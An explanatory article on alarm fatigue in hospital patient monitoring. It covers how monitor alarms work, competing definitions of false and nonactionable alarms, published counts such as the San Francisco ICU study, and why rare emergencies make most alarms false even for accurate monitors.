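# Alarm fatigue in clinical monitoring: why frequent false alarms slow the response to true ones

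## What do hospital monitors sound alarms about, and what is alarm fatigue?

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms, which observers attribute to exposure to many alarms that needed no action. Hospital staff and safety researchers use the term mostly for the alarms of physiologic monitors, bedside devices that continuously measure signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. Most of these alarms require no treatment. The concern is that nurses who hear them all day will respond late, or not at all, to one that matters. A patient's death in a Boston hospital in 2010 drew newspaper coverage of this concern.

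### From the sensor to the nurse

When a patient's blood oxygen drops, the monitor detects it through a clip that shines light through the finger. The monitor uses the light that comes through to compute the oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The number on the screen is an average over the last several seconds. A configuration manual from Philips, a large maker of monitors, gives an example with an averaging time of 10 seconds, a lower limit of 90 per cent, and a delay of 10 seconds between when the reading crosses that limit and when the alarm sounds.

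Suppose the true saturation drops instantly from 96 to 84 per cent. With a simple ten-second average, the displayed number falls below 90 about five seconds later. After another ten seconds and a short processing time, the alarm sounds. By then the patient has been short of oxygen for at least fifteen seconds.

The alarm also has a priority. On Philips bedside monitors, a red alarm marks a potentially life-threatening situation and a yellow alarm marks a less urgent one. At 84 per cent the alarm is yellow. The number flashes, a lamp lights up and, if the monitor uses the manufacturer's traditional sounds, a fairly low tone repeats every two seconds. The example settings have a second limit at 80 per cent, with a 20-second delay. Below that limit, the alarm turns red and a high-pitched tone repeats every second.

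The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, defines alarm priorities by how staff should adjust their work. Under the amendment published as *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a high-priority alarm means that staff should interrupt what they are doing. Medium priority means that they should re-plan their current work, and low priority means that they should allow for the problem in their future work.

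The nurse may be with another patient when the tone starts, so many systems relay the alarm. It may go to a central station, a screen that shows many patients at once. On Philips' central station, the patient's part of the screen turns blue until someone acknowledges the alarm or the condition ends (*Patient Information Center iX Instructions for Use*, 2025). The alarm may also go to the nurse's phone. Alarms arrive there in the order in which they occurred, so a yellow alarm from one bed arrives before a red alarm that follows it from another.

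A phone message about an alarm can include the alarm's name, the patient's vital signs and a short section of the waveform. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a ward at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia where the text message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses had to go and look or guess what the alarm was for.

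Pressing the acknowledge key silences the tone. If nobody presses it, a setting called latching determines when the alarm stops. A non-latching alarm stops by itself when the condition ends, while a latching alarm continues until someone acknowledges it, even if the patient has recovered. Hospitals can also mix the two, so that the message stays on the screen after the sound stops. Latching keeps a brief but serious event from going unnoticed, but it adds some noise after the condition has ended. A less obvious drawback is that on Philips monitors, if the same condition returns before anyone has acknowledged the latched alarm, the system neither lists it as a new alarm nor pages anyone about it.

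### Limits, rhythms and faults

The low-oxygen alarm is a vital sign alarm, which sounds when a number crosses a limit. For rhythm alarms, software finds each heartbeat in the electrocardiogram (ECG, the heart's electrical signal), labels it by its shape and timing, and applies rules to the sequence. The simplest rule is for asystole, in which the heart has stopped beating. The alarm sounds when the software finds no beat for longer than a threshold, which Philips lets hospitals set between 2.5 and 4 seconds. The alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, sounds when a run of abnormal beats reaches a set length and its rate exceeds a set limit.

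Technical alarms signal problems with the equipment. If an electrode comes off the patient's chest, the monitor displays "Leads Off", replaces the heart rate with a question mark, and sounds a tone. Most technical alarms are light blue and rank below patient alarms. Hospitals can raise some of them, such as the empty-battery alarm, to yellow or red, which makes sense because a monitor without power can't sound any other alarm.

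### Who decides when an alarm sounds

Each hospital chooses its default alarm limits in a configuration mode, which also contains the settings for alarm delays and sounds. The Philips configuration manual restricts this mode to people who have the hospital's authorisation and the password. At the bedside, staff can use ordinary menus to change the limits for an individual patient, subject to clinical judgement and hospital policy.

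Hospital policy can restrict changes to alarm limits that the monitor itself allows. In the Philadelphia hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, a doctor who ordered monitoring picked one of four preset profiles, for infants under six months, older infants, children or adults. Nurses needed a doctor's order to change the limits, even if they had repeatedly responded to the same harmless alarm.

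Staff can also pause alarms, for instance while washing a patient. The pause is usually set to last one to three minutes, but hospitals can make it indefinite. In a 2025 safety notice, Philips warned of patients left unwatched because someone had switched all alarms off by accident or did not know they were off.

### Invalid, nuisance and actionable alarms

Bonafide and colleagues sorted alarms with two questions: did the alarm report the patient's state correctly, and did it call for action?

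An invalid alarm, or a false alarm in the strict sense, misreports the patient's state. For example, a baby kicks, the sensor on the foot moves, and the monitor shows an oxygen saturation of 78 per cent in a child who is pink and well. A nuisance alarm reports the patient's state correctly but calls for no action, as when a toddler cries and the heart rate passes the upper limit for a minute. An actionable alarm is valid and leads to treatment, or to a consultation with another clinician at the bedside, as when the saturation has truly dropped to 84 per cent and the nurse turns up the oxygen.

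The Philadelphia definition of an actionable alarm also covers alarms that should have led to treatment or consultation but that staff missed or misread. Otherwise, an emergency that everybody ignored would count as an alarm that needed no action, and a study of alarm fatigue would miss the cases it was meant to find.

The IEC definitions avoid the same problem by relying on expert judgement instead of what the staff on duty happened to do. An alarm condition is clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that staff must act to prevent harm, and must do so within the time that the alarm's priority implies. A red alarm for a problem that could safely wait is therefore nonactionable, because its priority was too high. An alarm about something the nurse already knows is also nonactionable.

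The standard also uses "nuisance" more broadly than the Philadelphia researchers, who apply the term only to valid alarms. Under the standard, an alarm signal is a nuisance if, in the experts' view, its harm outweighs the benefit of acting on it, and an invalid alarm can qualify.

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) gives a third definition, used in Berlin in rules for labelling millions of stored alarms from patient records. It narrows the IEC definition, under which assessing the patient or correcting a badly chosen limit can count as action. The Berlin rules count only interventions against the patient's deterioration, in practice changes to breathing support or medication. This makes labelling fast enough for large datasets, but a real emergency to which nobody responded would be labelled "nonactionable" because the records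 would show no treatment.

The table applies the three schemes to the same events.

| Event | IEC | Bonafide and colleagues | Klopfenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kick disturbs the oxygen sensor; the child is well | False positive, never actionable | Invalid, nonactionable | Nonactionable if no treatment follows |
| A heart rate passes a badly chosen limit; the nurse checks the patient and corrects the limit | True positive, can be actionable | Valid but nonactionable (nuisance) | Nonactionable |
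| An electrode falls off; the nurse replaces it | True positive, because the equipment really has a fault | Nonactionable | Left out |
| Oxygen falls; the nurse increases the oxygen supply | True positive, actionable | Actionable | Actionable |

A researcher who asks whether the monitor measured correctly would call the heart rate alarm in the second row "true", while one who asks whether the patient needed anything would call it "false". Among the 194 heart rate alarms that Bonafide and colleagues recorded in intensive care, 95.4 per cent were valid and 1.0 per cent were actionable. The same recordings could therefore support a report that fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms were false, or that 99 per cent were. The Philadelphia researchers avoided the words "true" and "false" for this reason.

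### What alarm fatigue means

Definitions of alarm fatigue mostly draw on the same sequence of events. Staff hear so many alarms that they become overloaded and then desensitised, meaning that they react less and less to a repeated signal. Eventually they respond late or not at all. Writers disagree about which part of this sequence to call alarm fatigue.

The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN), a professional body, has used the term "alarm fatigue" in different ways. Its press release *American Association of Critical-Care Nurses outlines expected practices to manage clinical alarms* (2013) uses the term for sensory overload, which can then desensitise a person. A later release, *Practice Alert Outlines Alarm Management Strategies*, describes alarm fatigue as a result of desensitisation and a cause of slow responses. The guidance announced in that release, *Managing Alarms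 in Acute Care Across the Life Span* (2018), defines alarm fatigue as a risk to patient safety that arises when clinicians face too many alarms, particularly false or clinically insignificant ones, resulting in overload, desensitisation and late responses.

The IEC defines alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent alarm signals desensitise the person who should respond. The definition doesn't require the alarms to be false or useless, or the response to be late, though according to a note to it, a desensitised person's response "can be inadequate, delayed or non-existent". The standard has a separate term, alarm flood, for when staff receive more alarms than they can properly manage. A flood can cause fatigue, but it can also delay staff who aren't fatigued, because a nurse with three alarms sounding at once will be late to two of them.

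Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. A significant portion of the publications gave only a loose description or none. The review proposes a preliminary definition, in which repeated exposure to frequent or nonactionable alarms leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and "a gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness", which raises the risk of late or inadequate responses. This summarises the literature fairly, but it is less helpful as a definition for research because the "or" joins a mental state (desensitization) to a behaviour (reduced responsiveness), and the two need different evidence.

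Most researchers have studied alarm fatigue by asking staff about their mental state. Michels and colleagues list 27 uses of a measure in their review, of which 16 were questionnaires, including nine uses of the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire. Klopfenstein and colleagues describe a newer questionnaire from the Charité hospital in Berlin that covers the stress alarms cause and how staff cope with them. Only six studies in the review observed or measured anything directly on the ward, and some of those measurements, such as the number of alarms or the loudness of the room, capture the supposed cause of alarm fatigue rather than the fatigue itself.

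Staff's questionnaire answers may not match how they respond on the ward. A nurse may report that the alarms wear her out and still reach every patient within a minute. She has alarm fatigue if the term means strain or overload, but not if it means a slower response. Her colleague may feel well but take ten minutes because he is in the middle of a procedure on someone else, a delay that earlier alarms did not cause.

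Measuring behaviour therefore shows how long nurses take to respond, but not why. Bonafide and colleagues used video to time nurses from the start of an alarm until they entered the room or looked in through a door or window. Such recordings cannot distinguish a nurse who no longer notices the sound from one who hears it, remembers that this patient's last twenty alarms were harmless, and decides to finish what she is doing first. Only the first nurse is desensitised in the ordinary sense of the word, but both arrive late, and the patient waits just as long if the alarm is real.

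## How many alarms sound, and how many are false?

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco stored everything the monitors recorded in five adult intensive care units. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for 461 patients in 77 beds. An ethics committee waived consent because monitoring is part of routine intensive care, so the researchers could include every patient treated that month. They also included silent alarms, which appear only as text on the screen and which earlier studies had left out.

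In 31 days the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 about heart rhythm, 791,632 about technical faults and 612,927 about vital signs. Only 381,560 of them, or 15 per cent, made a sound. On average, patients occupied 65.9 of the 77 beds, so each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes, not counting the neighbouring beds.

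Most of the two and a half million alarms were therefore text on screens. A third of the total, 854,901 alarms, were for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. When hospitals began to monitor heart rhythm in the late 1960s, doctors thought that these beats led to lethal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to give drugs for them. Manufacturers designed the alarms to find patients who qualified for treatment. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but 24 years later the monitors still had the alarms, which the San Francisco hospital had set to silent.

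### Which rhythm alarms were false

Drew and colleagues checked six kinds of rhythm alarm that the hospital considered important enough to sound. In March 2013, 250 of the patients set off 12,671 of these alarms. For each one, four nurse scientists with doctorates looked at ten seconds of the ECG, then at the blood pressure and oxygen signals from the same moment. They accepted an asystole alarm as true if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same time, or if the patient's record documented a cardiac arrest. They rejected it if any part of the ECG showed a heartbeat, or if the oxygen sensor still picked up a regular pulse. Two of the scientists rated the same 300 alarms and agreed on 95 per cent. Fifteen of the 12,671 alarms remained undecided.

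| Alarm | What sets it off | Alarms | Patients | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 113 | 260 | 531 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Coarse waves without distinct heartbeats | 158 | 19 | 107 | 51 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | At least 6 ventricular beats in a row, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 183 | 502 | 3,352 | 86.8% |
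| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | At least 6 ventricular beats in a row, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 99 | 224 | 4,135 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 140 | 272 | 1,963 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | At least 3 ventricular beats in a row, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 39 | 40 | 1,219 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 250 | 1,405 | 11,251 | 88.8% |

"False" here means invalid, so it excludes alarms that were valid but needed no action. Drew and colleagues label the last column "false positive rate", but it gives the share of alarms that were false. A false positive rate is usually the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm.

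The alarm for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, was right two times out of three. The alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm sounded most often and was almost always false. Under practice guidelines this rhythm needs no treatment, so even the 224 true alarms were nuisance alarms. The manufacturer's default for this alarm is a silent message, but the San Francisco hospital had changed both it and the pause alarm to audible warnings. Without these two types, 6,071 alarms remain, of which 85 per cent were false. The hospital's choices therefore doubled the number of alarms in the sample but barely changed the share that were false. After the study, the hospital silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm and expected this to reduce audible alarms by more than 4,000 a month.

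The researchers began with the alarms that had sounded, so they could not count dangerous rhythms that the monitors missed. They report that several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month.

### From 3,861 alarms to twelve

Drew and colleagues followed the ventricular tachycardia alarms furthest, through to patient outcomes. Of 3,861 alarms, 502 were true, 334 of them from one patient and 168 from all the others. The one patient had a "ventricular storm", with repeated episodes that an implanted device ended without help from the staff.

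Most of these episodes were very brief. Only 25 lasted at least ten seconds, and only 12 lasted at least thirty, the threshold at which the guidelines recommend treating the rhythm in hospital. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. Three had do-not-resuscitate orders and died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived to leave hospital.

About one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320 signalled an episode that met the guidelines' threshold for treatment. All 12 of these long episodes were cardiac arrests, so Drew and colleagues considered a thirty-second delay before the alarm too extreme. The hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted the alarm to sound after ten seconds, and wanted a note in the patient's record whether or not anyone treated the episode. A ten-second delay would have removed 85 per cent of the 168 true alarms.

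An episode that needs no treatment may still be informative. In *Association of ventricular tachycardia burden with 30-day in-hospital mortality*, Vajta Gomez, Pelter and colleagues (2025) studied 5,679 hospital stays that included time in the same 77 beds between September 2013 and April 2015. True ventricular tachycardia occurred in 12 per cent of them. After adjustment for age, heart disease and other risks, the odds of dying in hospital within 30 days were 2.5 times as high for patients with one or two episodes as for patients with none, and 3.7 times as high for patients with three or more. The researchers did not separate episodes that needed treatment from those that did not, and a failing heart may well cause both the episodes and the death. Still, a doctor might want to know the next morning about episodes that needed no immediate response during the night.

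### Why the monitors were wrong

Most of the causes Drew and colleagues found involve how the software reads the ECG. Five electrodes on the patient's chest and trunk gave seven leads, each recording the heart's electrical signal from a different angle, but the bedside screen displayed only two of them.

Movement produced many of the false alarms for fast rhythms. In one example, six of the seven leads showed what looked like ventricular tachycardia. The seventh, which uses the left arm and left leg electrodes, showed a normal heartbeat, so the researchers suspected that the patient was right-handed and was doing something like brushing their teeth. The same movement produced a reading of 162 breaths a minute. The screen displayed only two leads, and the normal one was not among them, so a nurse who glanced at it would have seen what looked like a lethal rhythm. To find out that the alarm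 was false, the nurse would have had to look at the patient or print out all seven leads.

Weak signals cause the software to count too few beats. Each heartbeat produces a spike in the ECG, called the QRS complex. The spike can be small in some leads if the patient is very obese, has fluid around the heart, or has a heart that conducts electricity abnormally. If the software misses the spikes, it reports a pause, a slow rhythm or a stopped heart (asystole). In 91 per cent of the false asystole alarms and 94 per cent of the false pause alarms, the researchers could see heartbeats in at least one of the seven leads.

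Making the software detect smaller spikes could cause it to miss a cardiac arrest. The upper chambers of the heart produce small waves of their own, which can continue after the lower chambers have stopped pumping, and software that mistook these waves for heartbeats would not sound an alarm. An American standard for cardiac monitors therefore requires them to ignore anything smaller than 0.15 millivolts. Manufacturers often set the threshold higher, for instance at 0.5 millivolts, and may require a spike of that size in more than one lead. Drew and colleagues think this goes further than safety requires, especially when the pulse in the oxygen or blood pressure signal could confirm that the heart is beating.

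In other patients the spikes were large enough but had a misleading shape. In bundle branch block, one of the pathways that carry the signal through the lower chambers no longer conducts, so the signal takes a slower route and the spike is wide. Beats that start in the lower chambers are wide too, so the software can mistake the patient's ordinary rhythm for a ventricular one. Of the 461 patients, 41 had bundle branch block and another 48 had a pacemaker that drove the lower chambers, which also produces wide beats. The monitors had a pacemaker mode to recognise these beats, but staff had to switch it on, and did so for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

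Some of the excess came from alarm limits that did not fit the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute. The hospital's default upper limit was 130. Over six days the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for atrial fibrillation, or 211 an hour. These were nuisance alarms about a condition the staff already knew of. Nobody raised the limit to 150 or set the atrial fibrillation alarm to silent, although nurses could do both.

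Short fluctuations set off more alarms. The cardiac unit also used an alarm for changes in the ST segment, the part of the ECG that shows a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Diagnosing that shortage requires a change that lasts at least a minute, but 91 per cent of the 6,196 ST alarms were for shorter changes.

Poor electrode contact was a minor cause of false alarms, although hospitals often try to fix it first. The researchers rated the ECG signal as good in 75 per cent of the rhythm alarms they judged, and as poor in only 9 per cent of the false ones. Fresh electrodes can't help when the software misreads a clear signal, or when a patient with good electrodes moves for a few seconds.

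### One patient with 5,725 alarms

One patient set off 5,725 of the 12,671 judged alarms, or 45 per cent. Even if this patient spent the whole month in intensive care, that averages about 185 a day from six kinds of rhythm alarm. Of the 461 patients, 211 set off none of these six kinds.

The patient had bundle branch block, and the spikes in most leads were too small for the software. Drew and colleagues write that the chest lead had an adequate signal and that the software could have avoided the alarms by using it. A year later, however, in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue*, Pelter and Drew (2015) described the signal as weak in all seven leads, including the chest lead. They thought a nurse or doctor could probably have ended the alarms by moving the chest electrode to a spot with a stronger signal. If they are right, better use of the existing leads might not have been enough, and nearly half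 of the judged alarms were due to the position of one electrode.

The figure of 88.8 per cent includes this patient, but the main finding stands without them, since at least about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false. Drew and colleagues don't say how many of the outlier's 5,725 alarms were false. If all of them were, then 5,526 of the 6,946 alarms from the other 249 patients were false, or about 80 per cent. If some of the outlier's alarms were true, the share among the other patients was higher.

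The 334 true alarms from the patient with the ventricular storm skew the figures in the other direction. Without them, 95 per cent of the remaining ventricular tachycardia alarms were false, compared with 87 per cent in the table.

A percentage that pools all alarms gives a patient with 5,000 alarms 5,000 times the weight of a patient with one. It measures the chance that an alarm picked at random from that month was false, rather than what a typical patient or nurse experienced. The nurse assigned to the outlier patient heard a false rhythm alarm every few minutes, while a colleague next door may have heard none all day. With a different outlier in April, the figure could easily have been several points higher or lower.

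### Other monitors and newer counts

All the San Francisco figures come from one model of monitor made by GE Healthcare, which has funded research by Drew. Drew and colleagues compare their results with those from 447 intensive care patients in MIMIC II, a research database from a hospital with Philips monitors. There, 90.7 per cent of asystole alarms were false, against 67 per cent in San Francisco. The Philips monitors sounded less often, at 48 alarms per bed per day, but that sample included only patients with a pressure line in an artery. These patients are usually sedated, and patients who lie still set off fewer false alarms.

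Newer data suggest that false alarms are still common. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* (2025) compares a wireless patch with a conventional monitor, and a physician reviewed the alarms of both. On the conventional monitor, 8 of the 20 red alarms and 182 of the 581 yellow alarms were false. Ventricular tachycardia alarms were again unreliable, with 6 of 9 false, and 29 of 39 false for shorter runs. These numbers are small, but a much larger collection gives a similar result. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) draws on 5,037 annotated ventricular tachycardia alarms from intensive care, of which 28.6 per cent were true. This collection serves as a benchmark for algorithms, so it can't show how often such alarms sound on a unit. Researchers also chose its alarms differently from those in the San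 Francisco sample, so the lower false share, 71 per cent against 87 per cent, isn't evidence of progress.

Newer data on the number of alarms are plentiful but hard to compare. In Berlin, Klopfenstein and colleagues counted 13.5 million alarm starts on Philips monitors in intensive care between August 2019 and June 2021, but the logs were complete for only one unit, so this total doesn't yield a rate per bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, where the median infant had nine audible alarms an hour. At that rate, the oxygen sensor alone would produce 216 a day, more than all the sensors on a San Francisco bed. Half of the audible alarms lasted eight seconds or less, so many were over before a nurse could have reached the cot.

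Published rates for adult intensive care range from 48 to 1,503 alarms a day. The upper figure comes from *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites earlier research for an average of about 820 alarms per patient per day and a maximum of 1,503. These figures cover alarms from medical devices in general, which in intensive care can include ventilators and infusion pumps. Rates also depend on which alarms are counted. The San Francisco monitors produced 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about 1,250 alarms when silent ones are included.

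The share of technical alarms also varies by type of unit. In three Swedish emergency departments, 85 per cent of 396,011 alarms were technical, according to *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. The figure for San Francisco intensive care was 31 per cent. Emergency department staff connect and disconnect sensors all day as patients come and go, which probably explains much of the difference.

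### Where "72 to 99 per cent" comes from

Many articles on alarm fatigue state that 72 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms are false. MD+DI, a trade publication for the medical device industry, attributes the range to a 2013 article in a journal of the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. It also repeats a count from Johns Hopkins Hospital of 59,000 alarms in 12 days, or 350 per patient per day. These figures imply about 14 patients, so they must describe a single unit rather than the whole hospital.

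The range of 72 to 99 per cent comes from older observational studies. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) lists the likely candidates among 24 observational studies from 1980 to 2015. The upper end may come from a 2006 study of emergency patients with chest pain and a low risk of complications, in which 99.8 per cent of 1,762 alarms were not actionable. The lower end is harder to place. The closest match is a 1999 study of five French intensive care units, where 74 per cent of 3,188 alarms were not actionable. If this study is the source, the lower figure should not be described as the share of false alarms, because an alarm can be accurate and still require no action.

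Later sources give similar figures but describe the alarms differently. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) repeats the range of 72 to 99 per cent, but for alarms that are "nonactionable or clinically irrelevant". Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, give 80 to 99 per cent for ECG alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant", which covers both meanings. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published a range of 85 to 99 per cent in 2013. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) still cites it for alarms that are clinically insignificant. Readers in 2026 may take these ranges for current measurements, but most of the data behind them are more than ten years old.

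What counts as "false" can change the result completely, as it did with the heart rate alarms in Philadelphia. *Emergency department monitor alarms rarely change clinical management* (Fleischman, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) describes 53 hours of observation in an American emergency department with Philips monitors. One physician watched seven or eight rooms at a time, recorded 1,049 alarms and judged that 76 per cent of them reported the patient's state correctly. Only eight alarms, or 0.8 per cent, changed the patient's care, for example when a nurse adjusted a blood pressure drug after a brain haemorrhage. So 24 per cent of the alarms were false in the strict sense, while 99 per cent were "false" in the loose sense that they did not change care, which is often the sense behind the quoted range. All the alarms for asystole, ventricular tachycardia and interrupted breathing were invalid,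 so the most urgent alarms were also the least reliable. A single observer who knew the aim of the study made all these judgements, but an error of a few points would not close the gap between 24 and 99 per cent.

Paine and colleagues avoided the word "false" and grouped invalid and nuisance alarms as nonactionable, because the studies measured validity in too many different ways. They conclude that 74 to 99 per cent of alarms were nonactionable. However, their table suggests that the lower end should be 64 per cent, since 36 per cent of alarms on one adult ward were actionable.

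The studies differ so much partly because they monitored different patients and counted different alarms. The patients on that ward were recovering from surgery, and the researchers counted only alarms for low oxygen. They recorded 710 in 1,616 hours of monitoring, or fewer than one every two hours. The chest pain patients, whom doctors had already classed as low-risk, set off nearly five ECG alarms an hour, and almost none mattered. In children, the share of actionable alarms was 3 to 13 per cent in intensive care and 1 per cent on a ward in Philadelphia. The studies also vary in quality. In many of them, one person decided which alarms were actionable, sometimes a nurse who was caring for the patients at the same time. Paine and colleagues rated only four of the 24 studies, including the San Francisco one, as having a lower risk of bias.

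## Why are most alarms false even when the monitor is accurate?

Monitors make errors because they misread heartbeats and patients move, but false alarms heavily outnumber true ones mostly because emergencies are rare. Nearly all the moments that a monitor checks are harmless, so even a small error rate in those moments produces far more alarms than the emergencies do.

In a hypothetical 20-bed unit, monitors check each patient once a minute, which makes 28,800 checks a day. Four of those checks coincide with a real emergency. The monitors sound an alarm in 99 per cent of emergencies (their sensitivity) and at 1 per cent of the checks made when there is no emergency (their false positive rate).

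| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | about 4 | about 288 | about 292 |
| No alarm | 0.04 | 28,508 | 28,508 |
| All checks | 4 | 28,796 | 28,800 |

The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are true, is about 4 in 292, or 1.4 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

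The base rate is the share of checks that coincide with an emergency, here 4 in 28,800, or 0.014 per cent. The share of alarms that are true is found by dividing true alarms by all alarms, true and false, with both measured as a share of all checks.

Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would leave the PPV at 1.4 per cent, because the monitors already catch nearly every emergency. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the PPV to 12 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the unit could have only about four false alarms a day. That would take a false positive rate of about 0.014 per cent, or one error in about 7,300 harmless checks. This rate matches the base rate because, whenever sensitivity is close to 100 per cent, a PPV of 50 per cent requires false positives to be about as rare, per check, as emergencies.

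The same problem affects any warning of a rare danger. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that it persists even with very sensitive detectors and strict thresholds, and *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes it in collision warnings for cars. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the argument to tools that label defendants as at high risk of violence, and notes that the major validation studies rarely report the positive predictive value (PPV) at the thresholds courts use.

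Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, programmed the monitors in a ten-bed heart surgery unit with alarms that combined several sensors, and reviewed the results over 564 patient-days. The alarm for a fast heart rhythm with low blood pressure sounded 212 times and was correct 171 times, a PPV of 81 per cent. The alarm for tamponade, in which fluid around the heart keeps it from filling, sounded 24 times and was correct once, a PPV of 4 per cent. Yet the tamponade alarm produced fewer false alarms, 23 against 41, perhaps partly because fewer patients had the catheters it needed. With only one true alarm, two false ones would have been enough to bring its PPV below 50 per cent.

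### What papers mean by "false alarm rate"

In the invented unit, the false positive rate is 1 per cent, but 98.6 per cent of alarms are false. Clinical papers often use one name for both measures. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* gives the standard terms for these. The false positive rate is false alarms divided by all harmless cases, and the false discovery rate is false alarms divided by all alarms, which equals 1 − PPV. The phrase "false alarm rate" has at least three meanings.

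| Meaning | Calculation in the invented unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless checks that set off an alarm | 288 ÷ 28,796 | 1% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 288 ÷ 292 | 98.6% |
| False alarms per bed per day | 288 ÷ 20 | 14.4 |

The paper on collision warnings uses "false alarm rate" in the sense of the top row, since it describes systems with low false alarm rates whose alarms are mostly false. *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit* defines it as the share of alarms that are false, and *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* defines it as the number of false alarms per unit of recording time. Usage is also inconsistent in weather forecasting. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article in which the same researchers had mixed up the two terms. They checked 26 other articles that used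 the terms and found that 10 didn't follow the accepted definitions consistently.

In hospitals, it is easy to confuse the share of alarms that are false with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless moments that set off an alarm, because alarm records contain only alarms. A researcher can count the false alarms but not the harmless moments when the monitor stayed silent. In a trial of a bed sensor that warns nurses when a patient gets up, 38 of 119 alarms were false. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* reports this as a "false positive rate" of 31 per cent, and adds that the specificity could not be calculated. But specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so if one can't be calculated, neither can the other. Alarm records also leave out missed emergencies. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* had to treat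 the existing monitor as if it detected every relevant situation, because the data included only situations in which it had sounded.

Someone who mistook the San Francisco figure of 88.8 per cent for a false positive rate and applied it to the hypothetical unit would greatly overestimate the number of false alarms, expecting more than 25,000 a day.

### More signals and more checks

A real monitor follows several signals, often with an upper and a lower limit for each, while the invented monitors watch for only one kind of event. If five signals each had a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the unit would have 1,440 false alarms a day instead of 288, but still only four emergencies. If each emergency set off one of the five alarms, the PPV would fall to 0.3 per cent. If each set off all five, the PPV would stay at 1.4 per cent, but the staff would still hear five times as many false alarms.

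A patient is more likely to set off an alarm when each vital sign has its own limit. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* compared three sets of alarm rules on the same 76 patients, whom hospitals monitored at home. The set that judged each vital sign separately produced the most alarms. It produced at least one for 93 per cent of the patients with readings every 12 hours, and for all of them with readings every 15 minutes. The set that mostly required several abnormal signs together produced the fewest alarms.

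An alarm that combines signals from three sensors, and needs all three, can fail when any one of them does. Sensor errors alone can add no more to the alarm's failure rate than the sum of the sensors' individual error rates, since two sensors can fail at the same moment. Bitan and colleagues give that sum as the minimum failure rate, but their warning about combining signals is sound.

More frequent checks also create more chances for error, though not in proportion. Under the rules that mostly combined vital signs, going from 2 to 96 readings a day added only 0.9 alarms per patient per day. On surgical wards, however, *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that alarm rates from a combined score rose quickly as the score was calculated more often.

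The invented example assumes that every harmless minute has the same 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, whatever happened the minute before. Real checks on one patient are not independent, because a loose electrode at 3:00 is probably still loose at 3:01, and a heart rate just above its limit will keep crossing it. The San Francisco patient with 5,725 alarms is an extreme case of this repetition. True alarms also cluster, and all 171 true rhythm alarms in the heart surgery unit came from ten patients.

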